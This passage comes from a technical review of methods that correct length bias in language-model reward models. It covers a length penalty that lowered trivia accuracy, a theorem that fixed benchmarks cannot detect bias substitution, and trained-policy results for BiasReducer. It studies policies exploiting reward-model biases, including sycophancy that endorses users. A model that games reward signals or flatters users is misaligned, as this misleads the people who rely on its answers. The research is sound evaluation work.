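| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a test that used only those questions would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

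The result is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence of how it does so. Lamparth and colleagues explain the harm as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. Hedges make answers longer, and reward models tend to score answers higher without hedges, so both the length penalty and the reward model push the policy to drop them. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to recall relevant facts, which would lower accuracy without any shift in pressure.

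The penalty was also a fixed amount, not calculated to cancel a measured preference for length. Skywork-V2-Llama already penalized verbose mathematics solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues, so some of the harm may have come from overcorrection. A penalty matched to the model's measured bias on these prompts would be a fairer test of bias removal.

A length penalty also seemed likely to increase sycophancy by favoring responses that endorse the user. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to personal disputes in which other people had blamed the writer, those that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. In the training experiment, however, the rate at which the policy gave in to users did not change significantly, so such a correlation only suggests where a bias might move.

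### Why a fixed benchmark can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They classify corrections by two effects on the trained policy, leaving aside cases where quality stays the same:

| Quality of the policy's responses | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
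|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The proof uses a simple case with three features, which we can call length, confidence and true quality. The original reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus true quality.

Before training, the policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Training toward a reward c·y, where y lists a response's length, confidence and quality and c their weights, shifts the average response by Σc/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Σ₁₂/β and average quality by −Σ₁₃/β, where Σ₁₂ and Σ₁₃ are the covariances of length with confidence and with quality.

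With β = 1, removing the reward for length lowers quality by 0.5 if the policy's longer responses tend to be better (a covariance of 0.5 between length and quality), and raises it by 0.5 if they tend to be worse (a covariance of −0.5). A benchmark made of other responses can't distinguish these cases, even if it includes the true quality of each of those responses, because it doesn't show how length and quality covary in the policy's own responses. The theorem covers RewardBench, the main accuracy score on RewardBench 2, and RM-Bench.

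The theorem proves that a benchmark can mislead but doesn't show that this is common, so a benchmark could still predict most outcomes well in practice. The theorem also depends on the benchmark's responses differing from the policy's. A researcher who knows β can estimate what training will produce by sampling responses from the policy before training, scoring them with the reward model, and weighting each one by e^(score/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the policy rarely generated before.

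The definition of substitution is also broader than the name suggests, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, average confidence falls.

A second theorem shows that a researcher can classify the result of the correction by measuring the policy's responses before and after it, both for quality and for every unwanted feature besides the one corrected. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the features don't duplicate each other, and that the researcher can measure true quality and has a complete list of unwanted features. With an incomplete list, a test can show only that the bias hasn't moved to any listed feature.

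### Testing on the responses that optimization produces

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning with the reward model before and after the correction. They suggest using at least two policies from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Researchers should also report any change in the spread of the scores, because the spread affects training even when pairwise accuracy stays the same.

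None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed meets this standard. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Another 12 improved response quality after optimization, but their evaluations didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. Evaluations of the remaining 13 didn't measure how optimization affected quality.

*BiasReducer* comes closer than the other debiasing studies described here. The researchers trained two policies with RM-Mistral-7B, using both the original and the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' responses for quality on a scale of 1 to 10, as well as for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy:

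| Policy and reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
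| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training Qwen with the original reward model made its responses 57 words longer and barely improved their quality. Training it with the edited model improved quality more and added only 11 words. For Llama, quality was about the same with either reward model, but the edited one made its responses less verbose and less sycophantic. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the Hard scores, because the Hard comparisons were designed so that the worse response was longer.

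RM-Mistral-7B is still a favorable case, because it gained more from the edits on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench than any of the other four reward models. The quality scores also come from a single judge, and the comparison leaves out stated confidence and factual accuracy, the two measures that showed the harm from the length penalty. Both could be measured on the trained policies with existing methods.
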